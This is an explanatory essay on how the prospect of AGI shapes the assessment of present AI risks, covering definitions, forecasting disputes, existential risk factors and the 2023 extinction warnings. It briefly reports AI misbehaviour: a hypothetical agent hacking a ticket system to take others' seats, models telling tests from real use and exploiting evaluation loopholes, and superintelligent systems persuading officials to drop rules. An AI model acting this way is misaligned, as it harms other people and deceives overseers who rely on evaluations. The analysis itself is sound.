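# How preparing for artificial general intelligence affects the assessment of present AI risks

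## General AI, present AI and the ways writers connect their risks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Several companies have said they intend to build it. Less capable AI systems already screen job applications, write software and help criminals commit fraud, and people have long disagreed about how far the prospect of AGI should influence decisions about these systems. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, for example, one critic may count the people the advice has hurt, while another worries mainly about what a far more capable successor would do with the same fault. The two may want different safeguards, or the same safeguard for different reasons, and in many policy arguments people don't notice which kind of disagreement they are having.

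Two related terms differ in meaning from AGI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses "general-purpose AI" for any model or system that can perform a wide variety of tasks, which ordinary chatbots already do. "Transformative AI" describes AI by its effect on society, whatever its abilities.

### Why AGI has no agreed test

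OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that this sets two conditions. The system has to be capable across many kinds of work, and it has to do the work without a person directing each step. The charter gives no method for applying the definition, which would require listing the economically valuable work, deciding whether "most" refers to hours, wages or occupations, and comparing people with machines across the list.

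In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold for AGI with a scale. They rate systems on performance (how well they do) and generality (over how wide a range of tasks), with autonomy as a further scale. According to *AGI*, a briefing from METR, which evaluates AI systems, the five levels run from "Emerging", which matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", which beats every skilled person. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini counted as "Emerging AGI". DeepMind plans its safety work around the fourth level, "Exceptional", which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, put at the 99th percentile of skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks. On this scale, "AGI" covers both systems that already exist and ones that would outperform nearly every professional.

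DeepMind uses a simpler definition for the public. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. This is close to the most common meaning of the term, and AGI has this meaning below except where a specific writer's definition is being discussed. The definition still needs a way to measure whether an AI meets it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google follow-up to the levels framework, says that such measurement lacks empirical grounding and that policymakers struggle to write good rules as a result. It proposes starting from a list of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

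Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2026 essay that the term "AGI" has outlived its usefulness. In the early 2000s it marked a contrast with "narrow" systems that could read zip codes or filter spam. No system that anyone could build then came close to any definition of AGI, so the differences between definitions hardly mattered. AI abilities have since improved unevenly (the field's word is "jagged"), so a system can now meet one definition while falling well short of another. Toner compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud that is easy to point at from a distance but no help once one is inside it. She notes that serious people announced AGI's arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

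She advises naming the specific milestone one cares about, such as fully automated AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. That seems right for new forecasts and new rules. It helps less with past decisions, because people made them with "AGI" in mind, and replacing the term with a more precise one would hide what they were expecting.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 was a new example of what Toner had complained about. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He also told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted (Forlini,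 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). On whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had made it one) and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report that Siegler quotes. OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim to AGI.

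The launch settled little by the charter's standard. Business Standard reported that Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step workflows. Neither score translates into a share of the economy's work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch.

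ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence, reported much stronger results but drew a more modest conclusion. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark gives a system unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the system must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 per cent under a second set-up that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. In the second set-up, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation still wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games, unlike the world, are closed and deterministic.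 When it released the benchmark, it had also said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. History supports his view so far. Chess once looked like a fair test of general intelligence, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, it lacked the general intelligence even to play checkers.

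On the same day, the president of the company that built the model considered it AGI, while the foundation on whose test it had scored close to the maximum did not think this had been demonstrated. Both had read the results correctly. A plan or law that takes effect "when AGI arrives" therefore has no agreed starting date, and anyone who bases an argument about present policy on AGI should define the term.

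### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Many writers avoid the word AGI and sort AI risks into "near-term" and "long-term" ones, but these labels are defined inconsistently. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) reviewed the definitions and found that one author would define near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. They separated four dimensions, each a matter of degree. Capability is how advanced the AI has to be before the problem arises. Impact is when society feels the effects and how far into the future they reach. Certainty is how well anyone understands the problem, and extremity is how large the harm could be.

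Two risks show the difference this makes: a biased hiring tool, and an attack on a power grid by hackers who use AI. The placements below are judgements, and several are debatable.

| Dimension | Biased hiring tool | AI-assisted attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Existing narrow systems are enough | Needs strong hacking ability, though not AGI |
| Impact | Begins at once; lost jobs and pay can affect people for decades | Begins at once if the attack works; most of the damage may fall within days or weeks |
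| Certainty | Fairly high, because researchers can test a tool on matched applications | Lower: it depends on the attackers, on the grid's defences and on how much the AI adds |
| Extremity | Small in each decision, large only in total | Potentially severe in a single event |

How severe or uncertain a harm is doesn't show when it could happen. Most people would call the hiring tool near-term and might well call the grid attack long-term, because it is severe and uncertain. Yet OpenAI already rates Astra as able, under the right conditions, to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. The effects of the hiring tool could also easily outlast those of a blackout.

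Prunkl and Whittlestone worry most about that last kind of case, because people who treat "long-term" as a property of advanced AI alone overlook the lasting effects of simple AI. The labels also lead people to dispute claims their opponents never made. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem already.

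### Four connections between present and future risk

Writers connect risks from today's AI to risks from later systems in at least four ways. The grouping is an informal convenience, and many people use more than one of these connections at once.

Writers most often connect present and future risks by treating present failures as early forms of later ones. Dragan and colleagues say that insight into present-day harms improves the understanding of severe harms further off. They imagine an AI system that is asked to buy cinema tickets and hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people already hold. The harm in this case is minor, but the worry is that a system with access to something more important would pursue its goal in the same way. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had the same connection in mind when he told Axios that the coming year of AI agents (systems that carry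 out tasks with little supervision) would be "a little bit like a practice run". This reasoning depends on the early and late failures having the same cause. If better training removes a fault entirely, that fault did not predict a later failure, so faults that survive several generations of models despite efforts to fix them are much better evidence of future risk.

Present harms can also add up to larger ones without any more advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether the injustices of current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and whether applications that rely on large amounts of data are changing what people regard as private. In the extreme version, called accumulative risk, many smaller harms weaken institutions until the damage is existential. Someone who holds this view can take catastrophe seriously without being interested in AGI. Each harm is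 real, but the claim about their combined effect is as speculative as most claims about AGI.

Later AI rules tend to build on the definitions, reporting duties and inspection habits that laws and company policies establish for present models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legal requirements. Someone who expects AGI may therefore support a modest rule mainly because later rules can build on it. Bad rules can persist in the same way, and setting a precedent is a weak justification for a rule that does nothing useful for the systems it already covers.

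Unlike the other connections, competition for attention and money sets present and future risks against each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe a "near-term" camp that calls long-term concerns a distraction from real problems, and some in a "long-term" camp who reply that the problems they focus on are much larger. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Bengio and colleagues made a trade-off of this sort in their safety report. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability. Bengio and colleagues say they aim to complement other bodies that do cover those concerns. This shows only that one document changed its scope. To show that concern about AGI harms present victims, a critic would need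 evidence that it moved money or effort away from them or kept legislators from passing laws.

### Approximate continuity and the evidence dilemma

The idea of early forms depends on an assumption about how AI develops. Shah and colleagues assume what they call approximate continuity, which means that general AI capabilities will not make large, discontinuous jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. Their example of a violation is a single step from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. They think some major unforeseen problem would very likely appear after such a step. If progress is continuous, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and find flawed assumptions as they go. They can also plan for the abilities that might plausibly arrive over the next few increases in scale,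 and leave anything beyond that for later.

The assumption that progress is continuous does not limit its speed. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will begin to automate AI research, so many small steps could happen in very little time. A regulator could then have only a few months to react, even if progress were continuous in their sense.

Astra's leap on one benchmark is compatible with gradual change in general ability. ARC Prize called the model a "noticeable step-function change", which is hard to dispute on ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 per cent by Forlini's account. But the inputs had grown too, since OpenAI described Astra's training run as its largest by far, on more than 100,000 processors. Other tests also moved much less. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports a rise from 53.6 to 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last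 Exam. Gradual change in general ability is less comforting for anyone whose safety plan depends on the ability that leapt.

Another objection is that testing may miss dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so such capabilities could go undetected before release. Even if abilities grow smoothly, a developer learns from each generation only what its tests detect.

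Evidence about a risk may also arrive too late to be useful. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Several companies faced a version of this dilemma in 2025, when they did not know whether new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons and their tests could not rule it out. They released the models with additional safeguards.

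Shah and colleagues use the same phrase, but they argue that preparation for harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly has to start before the evidence is clear, because nobody can wait for such a harm to happen before deciding how to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues describe the drawbacks of both acting early and waiting, and recommend no policy. Whether thin evidence justifies a safeguard depends a good deal on how easily the safeguard can be undone. A company can remove an unnecessary filter from a chatbot in an afternoon, whereas a legislature may take years to repeal an unnecessary law, so the same evidence might justify the filter but not the law.

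## Whether AI can transform society before it is generally intelligent

Delaying a safeguard until AGI exists makes sense only if AI's largest effects won't come sooner, which several writers doubt. "Transformative AI" is defined only by its effects on society, so a system or collection of systems could qualify while failing at tasks that most children can do. This definition allows for a transformation before AGI but is not evidence that one will happen, and most of the dispute is about whether to expect one.

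### How large a change counts as transformative

The best-known definition of "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky chose those two because he thought both had permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

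The comparison leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed version that AI could satisfy in any of three ways. AI could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology, which then drives the transition. It could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages in 2016. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition itself.

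Karnofsky argued that transformative AI doesn't strictly require AGI, because AI could have that much impact by outperforming people in a few domains. One of his examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, though he admitted that he couldn't share everything he based the estimate on. His test of whether AI can do people's jobs fits awkwardly into a definition based on AI's effects, because AI could pass it while most employers still preferred to hire people.

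*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) uses a numerical threshold instead of a historical comparison, and counts AI as transformative if it replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. In 2018, 164 people at three AI conferences completed a survey whose questions used neither "AGI" nor "transformative AI". The median respondent gave even odds that within 10 years (by 2028) AI systems could together do half of all the tasks people are paid to do. For 90 per cent of tasks, the median was 25 years for AI systems together and 32.5 years for a single "broadly capable" system. For 99 per cent, both medians were 50 years.

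The respondents apparently thought that a collection of limited systems would be able to do most tasks before any single general system could. Part of the gap between the two estimates follows from the wording, because one system that could do 90 per cent of tasks would also satisfy the question about combined systems. The respondents also estimated what would be feasible, whereas the definition requires AI to have replaced people. Someone could expect AI to be able to do half of all paid tasks in 2028 and still expect people to be doing nearly all of them.

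In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) argue that people use "transformative" for changes of very different sizes, and they divide such changes into three levels. Every level requires "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. Electricity qualifies because removing it now would very likely kill a great many people. The levels differ in how much of life the change affects and how extreme it is.

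| Level | Criterion | Historical parallel | Possible route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare | Wider use of existing surveillance tools; drone swarms |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Larger language models; systems that learn to make decisions from recorded data |
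| Radically transformative AI | Change that is also extreme enough to alter radically the measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Many separate services, or one human-level system, able to do most economically relevant tasks |

The lowest level needs no further technical progress. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that governments could irreversibly change policing, privacy and their own power over citizens just by using the tools they already had more widely. They left biased systems out of the framework because they thought humanity's considerable progress against bias over the past century showed that the problem was reversible to a significant degree. That seems hasty, since Whittlestone herself, writing with Prunkl, left open whether unfair algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality.

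Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for the top level, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use it for the middle level, where the parallel is electricity. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* stresses that the foundation means an extremely large change, and accepts that other people legitimately use such terms for smaller ones. Two people can therefore agree that transformative AI will come before AGI while expecting changes of very different sizes.

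Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone see no guarantee that the levels of transformation will arrive in order, so one level may not serve as a warning of the next. Nuclear weapons, for example, changed warfare without leading directly to any broader transformation. A radical change might also come without smaller ones before it, in which case preparing for it would be quite different.

### Drexler's collection of specialised services

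AI that is superhuman at one task could transform one field. To transform a whole economy without AGI, AI would have to cover most kinds of work in some other way, and Drexler (2019) describes one in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He notes that most AI in use provides services, such as translation, image recognition and web search, which each take a request and return a result. He expects developers to keep adding services until together they can do nearly everything people might want done, and calls the result "comprehensive AI services". The collection would then have general ability, but no single program would need to do everything or pursue its own goals.

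The collection can keep growing because AI can do the work of building AI. If advances in AI let people automate and speed up human tasks one after another, those advances will also speed up AI research, including the development of new services, because that research consists of human tasks. By 2019 researchers were already using automated searches to find better network designs. In Drexler's account, the improvement comes from many tools and teams, and people can still inspect the steps, whereas earlier writers had mostly imagined a single agent that rewrites its own code.

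Drexler uses translation as his example of a service that could be extremely capable and still fairly safe. A superb translator would need to know a good deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but the job ends when the text is finished and doesn't require long-term plans or gathering resources. Drexler still thinks that faster automation of research makes conventional risks more urgent, including criminal use, destabilising military applications and economic disruption. He also thinks it makes the extreme scenarios more credible, since systems with broad abilities could appear quite quickly.

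AI developers have since taken a route that the report did not predict. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although technology based on large language models had moved far from anything he had anticipated. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was more critical. It argued that the report had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses, and had given the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task.

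The complaint matters because a foundation model is already broad before anyone builds a service on it. Thousands of specialised products may run on the same model and share its faults, which makes it harder to argue that the systems transforming society are limited ones. Even in the original version, whether the transformation comes "before AGI" depends on how AGI is defined. A collection of services that matched people at most cognitive tasks would count as AGI if treated as one system, and Drexler's subtitle describes such services "as General Intelligence".

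### How present AI could add to existential risk

The definitions so far include beneficial changes, such as a cure for most diseases, as well as harmful ones, such as a police state. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) consider only harmful cases and ask how existing AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's concept of a risk factor, which is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, though it may pose no existential threat itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war itself, but the war could push governments to use or invent weapons that humanity might not survive.

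Their causal diagram links present AI to sources of existential risk, including nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change, unaligned AGI and stable repressive regimes. It does so through AI's effects on cybersecurity, on social media and on relations between states, companies and citizens. Some of these effects influence a particular danger, while others influence all of them at once by making political decisions worse or diverting money and attention from prevention.

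Social media recommender systems could make a pandemic worse. Companies earn advertising revenue by keeping people on their sites, so they train these systems to choose posts that hold attention. The systems favour emotionally charged material, including false claims, and tend to show people more of what they already believe. Some of those people come to distrust health authorities and refuse to quarantine, wear masks or accept a vaccine. A disease that a cooperative public could have contained then spreads further, and if it is deadly enough, this could turn a disaster into an existential catastrophe.

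The evidence is weaker for the later steps in this path. Companies train systems to maximise engagement, and false claims about vaccines circulated widely on social media during the COVID-19 pandemic. It's much harder to establish how many people refused a vaccine because of a recommender system, since they could have heard the same claims from friends or on television. The final step has no precedent, because no recorded pandemic has come close to ending humanity's prospects.

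As an invented example, if the chance of an existential pandemic this century were 1 in 1,000 and weaker public cooperation raised it by a tenth, the increase would be 1 in 10,000, and AI would be responsible for only part of that. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Ord's estimate that the existential risk from unaligned AI this century is 1 in 10. On figures like these, AI's effect on public cooperation looks like a minor risk factor by comparison, but it comes from systems already in use, and people could reduce it without first settling when AGI will arrive.

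Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen attach no probabilities to the diagram. They observe that AI's effects on relations between states bear on five of their six sources of risk and suggest paying particular attention to these effects, but they call any such deduction speculative at best. They also set aside most of AI's benefits, so the diagram can't show whether AI raises or lowers existential risk overall. Rivalry between states is unusual because beliefs about AI may affect it as much as AI itself does. If governments think they are in an AI race, they may cut corners on safety and cooperate less, even if the prize doesn't exist.

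In these accounts, a virus or a war still causes the final catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether a single final event is necessary. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis with an "accumulative" one. The decisive hypothesis is the conventional view, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. Ord likewise insists that an existential catastrophe is "a single decisive event". In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms, usually classed as AI ethics issues, build up until they pass critical thresholds.

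Nobody has measured how much damage courts, elections or a free press can take before they fail, and societies also repair themselves, so a long list of AI harms doesn't show that the harms are adding up to a collapse. To make the accumulative case, someone would need to show that AI damages institutions faster than people can repair them. The case would be stronger if they also showed that damage to one institution makes the next easier to damage.

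In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. When AI becomes a cheaper substitute in these roles, that reason for serving people weakens. For instance, a government that raised most of its revenue from automated companies could ignore its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments do, and the companies could use their wealth to lobby for rules that speed up the replacement of people. People might permanently lose the ability to influence the institutions they live under, even if no AI system rebels and each step looks sensible to whoever takes it.

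The argument shows that a catastrophe from very capable AI could be slow. It offers less support for the idea that limited AI is enough to cause one, because the mechanism depends on machines that compete with people in nearly every role. For example, a government that automates a tenth of its clerical work still needs its taxpayers.

### Why diffusion may take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI's economic and social effects will unfold over decades, because inventing new methods, turning them into products and getting people and organisations to adopt them are all slow processes. Adoption can mean retraining staff, reorganising work and changing the law. They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty.

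*AGI is not a milestone*, their follow-up of May 2025, applies the argument to AGI. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread through society. Annual growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 per cent, and the period was remarkable because growth continued for so long. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to tasks that nobody has automated yet as AI spreads, so a model that could do most current work would not immediately put most workers out of a job.

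Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. Capability is what a system can do when given a specified task, while power is its ability to change the outside world, which depends on the access people give it. They argue that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, conflates the two in his description of "powerful AI". He begins with proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, and then includes ordering materials and giving people directions, which require power. A system can order materials only if someone has given it an account and a budget. They think that businesses have strong incentives to keep AI under supervision, and that regulators can strengthen those incentives where necessary.

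The distinction is weakest for hacking and persuasion, because a system that is good enough at either could gain access that nobody meant to give it. For most other abilities, the distinction usefully corrects the habit of treating a benchmark score as a measure of danger.

On this view, OpenAI's charter definition describes the state of the world more than it describes any system. Whether AI outperforms medical researchers, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people shouldn't and won't allow this. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which had immediate effects and whose builders could see at once that they had succeeded. Neither would be true of AGI, in their view, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act.

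Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have transformative effects long before it is humanlike in every respect, because its abilities are so uneven. But they count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the transformation they have in mind is closer to the middle level of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale than to the top. They acknowledge that they could be wrong about whether AI will speed up its own development, and they want early-warning systems for it.

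Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will rapidly take over most work, since millions of employers would have to change what they do. It is a much weaker reason to discount the risk from AI surveillance, because one government can decide for a whole country. It is almost no reason to discount harm from recommender systems, which spread through society years ago.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

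The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to start improving itself in a rapid loop within 2 to 10 years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor in detail and quotes much of the evidence it disputes. Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. In one of their examples, a hospital tool for detecting sepsis had done well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. They concluded that safety concerns would continue to slow adoption wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

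The AI Futures Project thinks this evidence comes from an earlier kind of AI. Few hospitals bought good sepsis predictors, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Staff can adopt a chatbot without their employer's agreement because it needs no installation or approval from a purchasing committee. The group also argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. In July 2025, after an update, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its developer took it down briefly, and after it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

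Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use took up between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that time is a poor measure of importance, because an official could use a single session with an AI to work out a country's tariff rates. Some journalists suspected that this had happened in the United States in April 2025, but the government denied it.

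The surveys show that professionals quickly began using AI for advice, even in medicine and law. But a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision, so the surveys are weak evidence of how soon hospitals will let AI act alone, the kind of adoption that caution should slow most. The Grok episode is better evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's trust in commercial incentives, because the company released the update even though it had a great deal to lose.

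The AI Futures Project could accept that most of the economy will be slow to adopt AI, because its forecast depends mainly on three early adopters: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and can use a new model for research immediately. If this produced a superintelligent system, they could use it to overcome other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to relax bureaucratic rules. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. The group considers this a serious gap because so much of the talk of an arms race is about military power.

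Both sides expect continuous progress, but the AI Futures Project expects it to become extremely fast. It compares this progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski safely.

The two sides also disagree about how much weight to give uncertain risks. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues goals that nobody intended, with disastrous results, by far the most "speculative" risk they discuss. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that researchers could find out whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They don't count nuclear war as speculative, because its probability depends mostly on events that haven't happened yet, and more observation won't remove that uncertainty.

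They don't explicitly say to neglect speculative risks, but the AI Futures Project reads them as advising this and objects that nuclear war is not so different from those risks. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. Two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold. For both nuclear war and AI, facts that nobody yet has, such as a government's secret plans or how future AI systems will behave, could change the estimate drastically. The AI Futures Project adds that people reasoned the same way in early 2020, when they declined to prepare for COVID-19 because nobody had proved that the virus would spread worldwide.

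The objection about nuclear war succeeds, at least against a sharp division between the two kinds of risk. A weaker distinction is still useful, because it makes sense to fund research early where it can settle a question, and Narayanan and Kapoor do make reducing uncertainty a main aim of policy. That doesn't mean a government should do nothing in the meantime. Astronomers kept measuring the asteroid YR4 because a 2 per cent chance of impact was too high to ignore.

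The distinction also creates a problem for people who worry mainly about present AI. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the erosion of social trust as a real risk, but the AI Futures Project points out that nobody has a precise model of that either. The same is true of accumulative risk in general. If uncertainty about the mechanism is reason enough to set misalignment aside, it also rules out most slow routes to catastrophe. The two groups are closer in practice than this suggests. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as roughly 75 per cent allies, and members of both groups signed a joint statement in November 2025.

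### Which premises evidence can test

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from diffusion depends on adoption staying slow where mistakes have serious consequences, and on people continuing to supervise the systems they adopt. Researchers can check both conditions. Employment and output figures show how far AI has changed the economy, but with a delay. Researchers could detect changes sooner by recording how many working hours involve AI and, above all, what organisations let it do without a person's approval. If hospitals and banks routinely let AI systems take consequential actions alone within a few years of buying them, that would be strong evidence against their argument.

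They also doubt that AI will meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They believe people are already close to the limit in both areas, because so much of the outcome is unpredictable. Forecasting tournaments can test the claim about elections directly. The AI Futures Project accepts that forecasting is a well-chosen example, but notes that human forecasters have improved a great deal since the 1980s, so anyone who had declared a limit then would have been wrong. Persuasion is harder to test, because experimenters can't ethically talk people into seriously harming themselves. Winning debates and raising money for charity are easier to study, but neither clearly involves persuading people to act against their own interests.

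The AI Futures Project's argument depends most on the premise that AI will speed up AI research faster than new bottlenecks appear. Outsiders could test this premise if AI companies released figures on how much progress they make with a given amount of computing power and staff. If AI did most of the research work for a few years and progress stayed at its old pace, that would be strong evidence against the premise. No one can test the further claim that a superintelligent system could remove the remaining political and industrial obstacles until someone builds such a system.

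Claims that present AI could transform society need evidence about causes. Researchers can, for example, compare people who see a ranked feed with people who see posts in chronological order, and measure whether they differ in trust or in willingness to accept a vaccine. They can also partly test whether changes are irreversible, because organisations sometimes drop an AI system. If a town gives up automated surveillance, researchers can see whether the old practices return. But nobody can run an experiment on whether many such changes together would bring down a society's institutions. Someone who believes in accumulative risk therefore faces the same evidence dilemma as someone who fears misaligned AGI, and has to decide how much to spend on prevention before anyone knows where the threshold is.

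## The 2023 extinction warnings and the charge that they distract from present harms

In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made chatbots familiar to the public, warnings about AI catastrophe moved from specialist papers into the news. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in late March, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. If the laboratories would not stop, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. It proposed that developers and outside experts use the time to agree on safety rules that independent auditors could check. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the organisers did not want to halt AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market.

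Much of the letter, which more than 31,000 people eventually signed, concerned AI that already existed. Its signatories asked about propaganda and lost jobs before asking about "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. They wanted developers to make current systems more accurate and transparent, and governments to establish regulators, watermarking for synthetic media, and liability for harm caused by AI. But the letter became famous for its proposed pause and its discussion of losing control of civilisation.

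The second warning, on 30 May, was a single sentence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its signatories included the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, but it proposed no policy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reproduced a short preamble, which said that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to open up discussion.

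### What the critics objected to

The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, and the people who wrote that paper were among the first to object. Timnit Gebru's research institute published their reply, DAIR (2023), within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They said the letter addressed none of the harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and holding them accountable for what their products generate. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege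 that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

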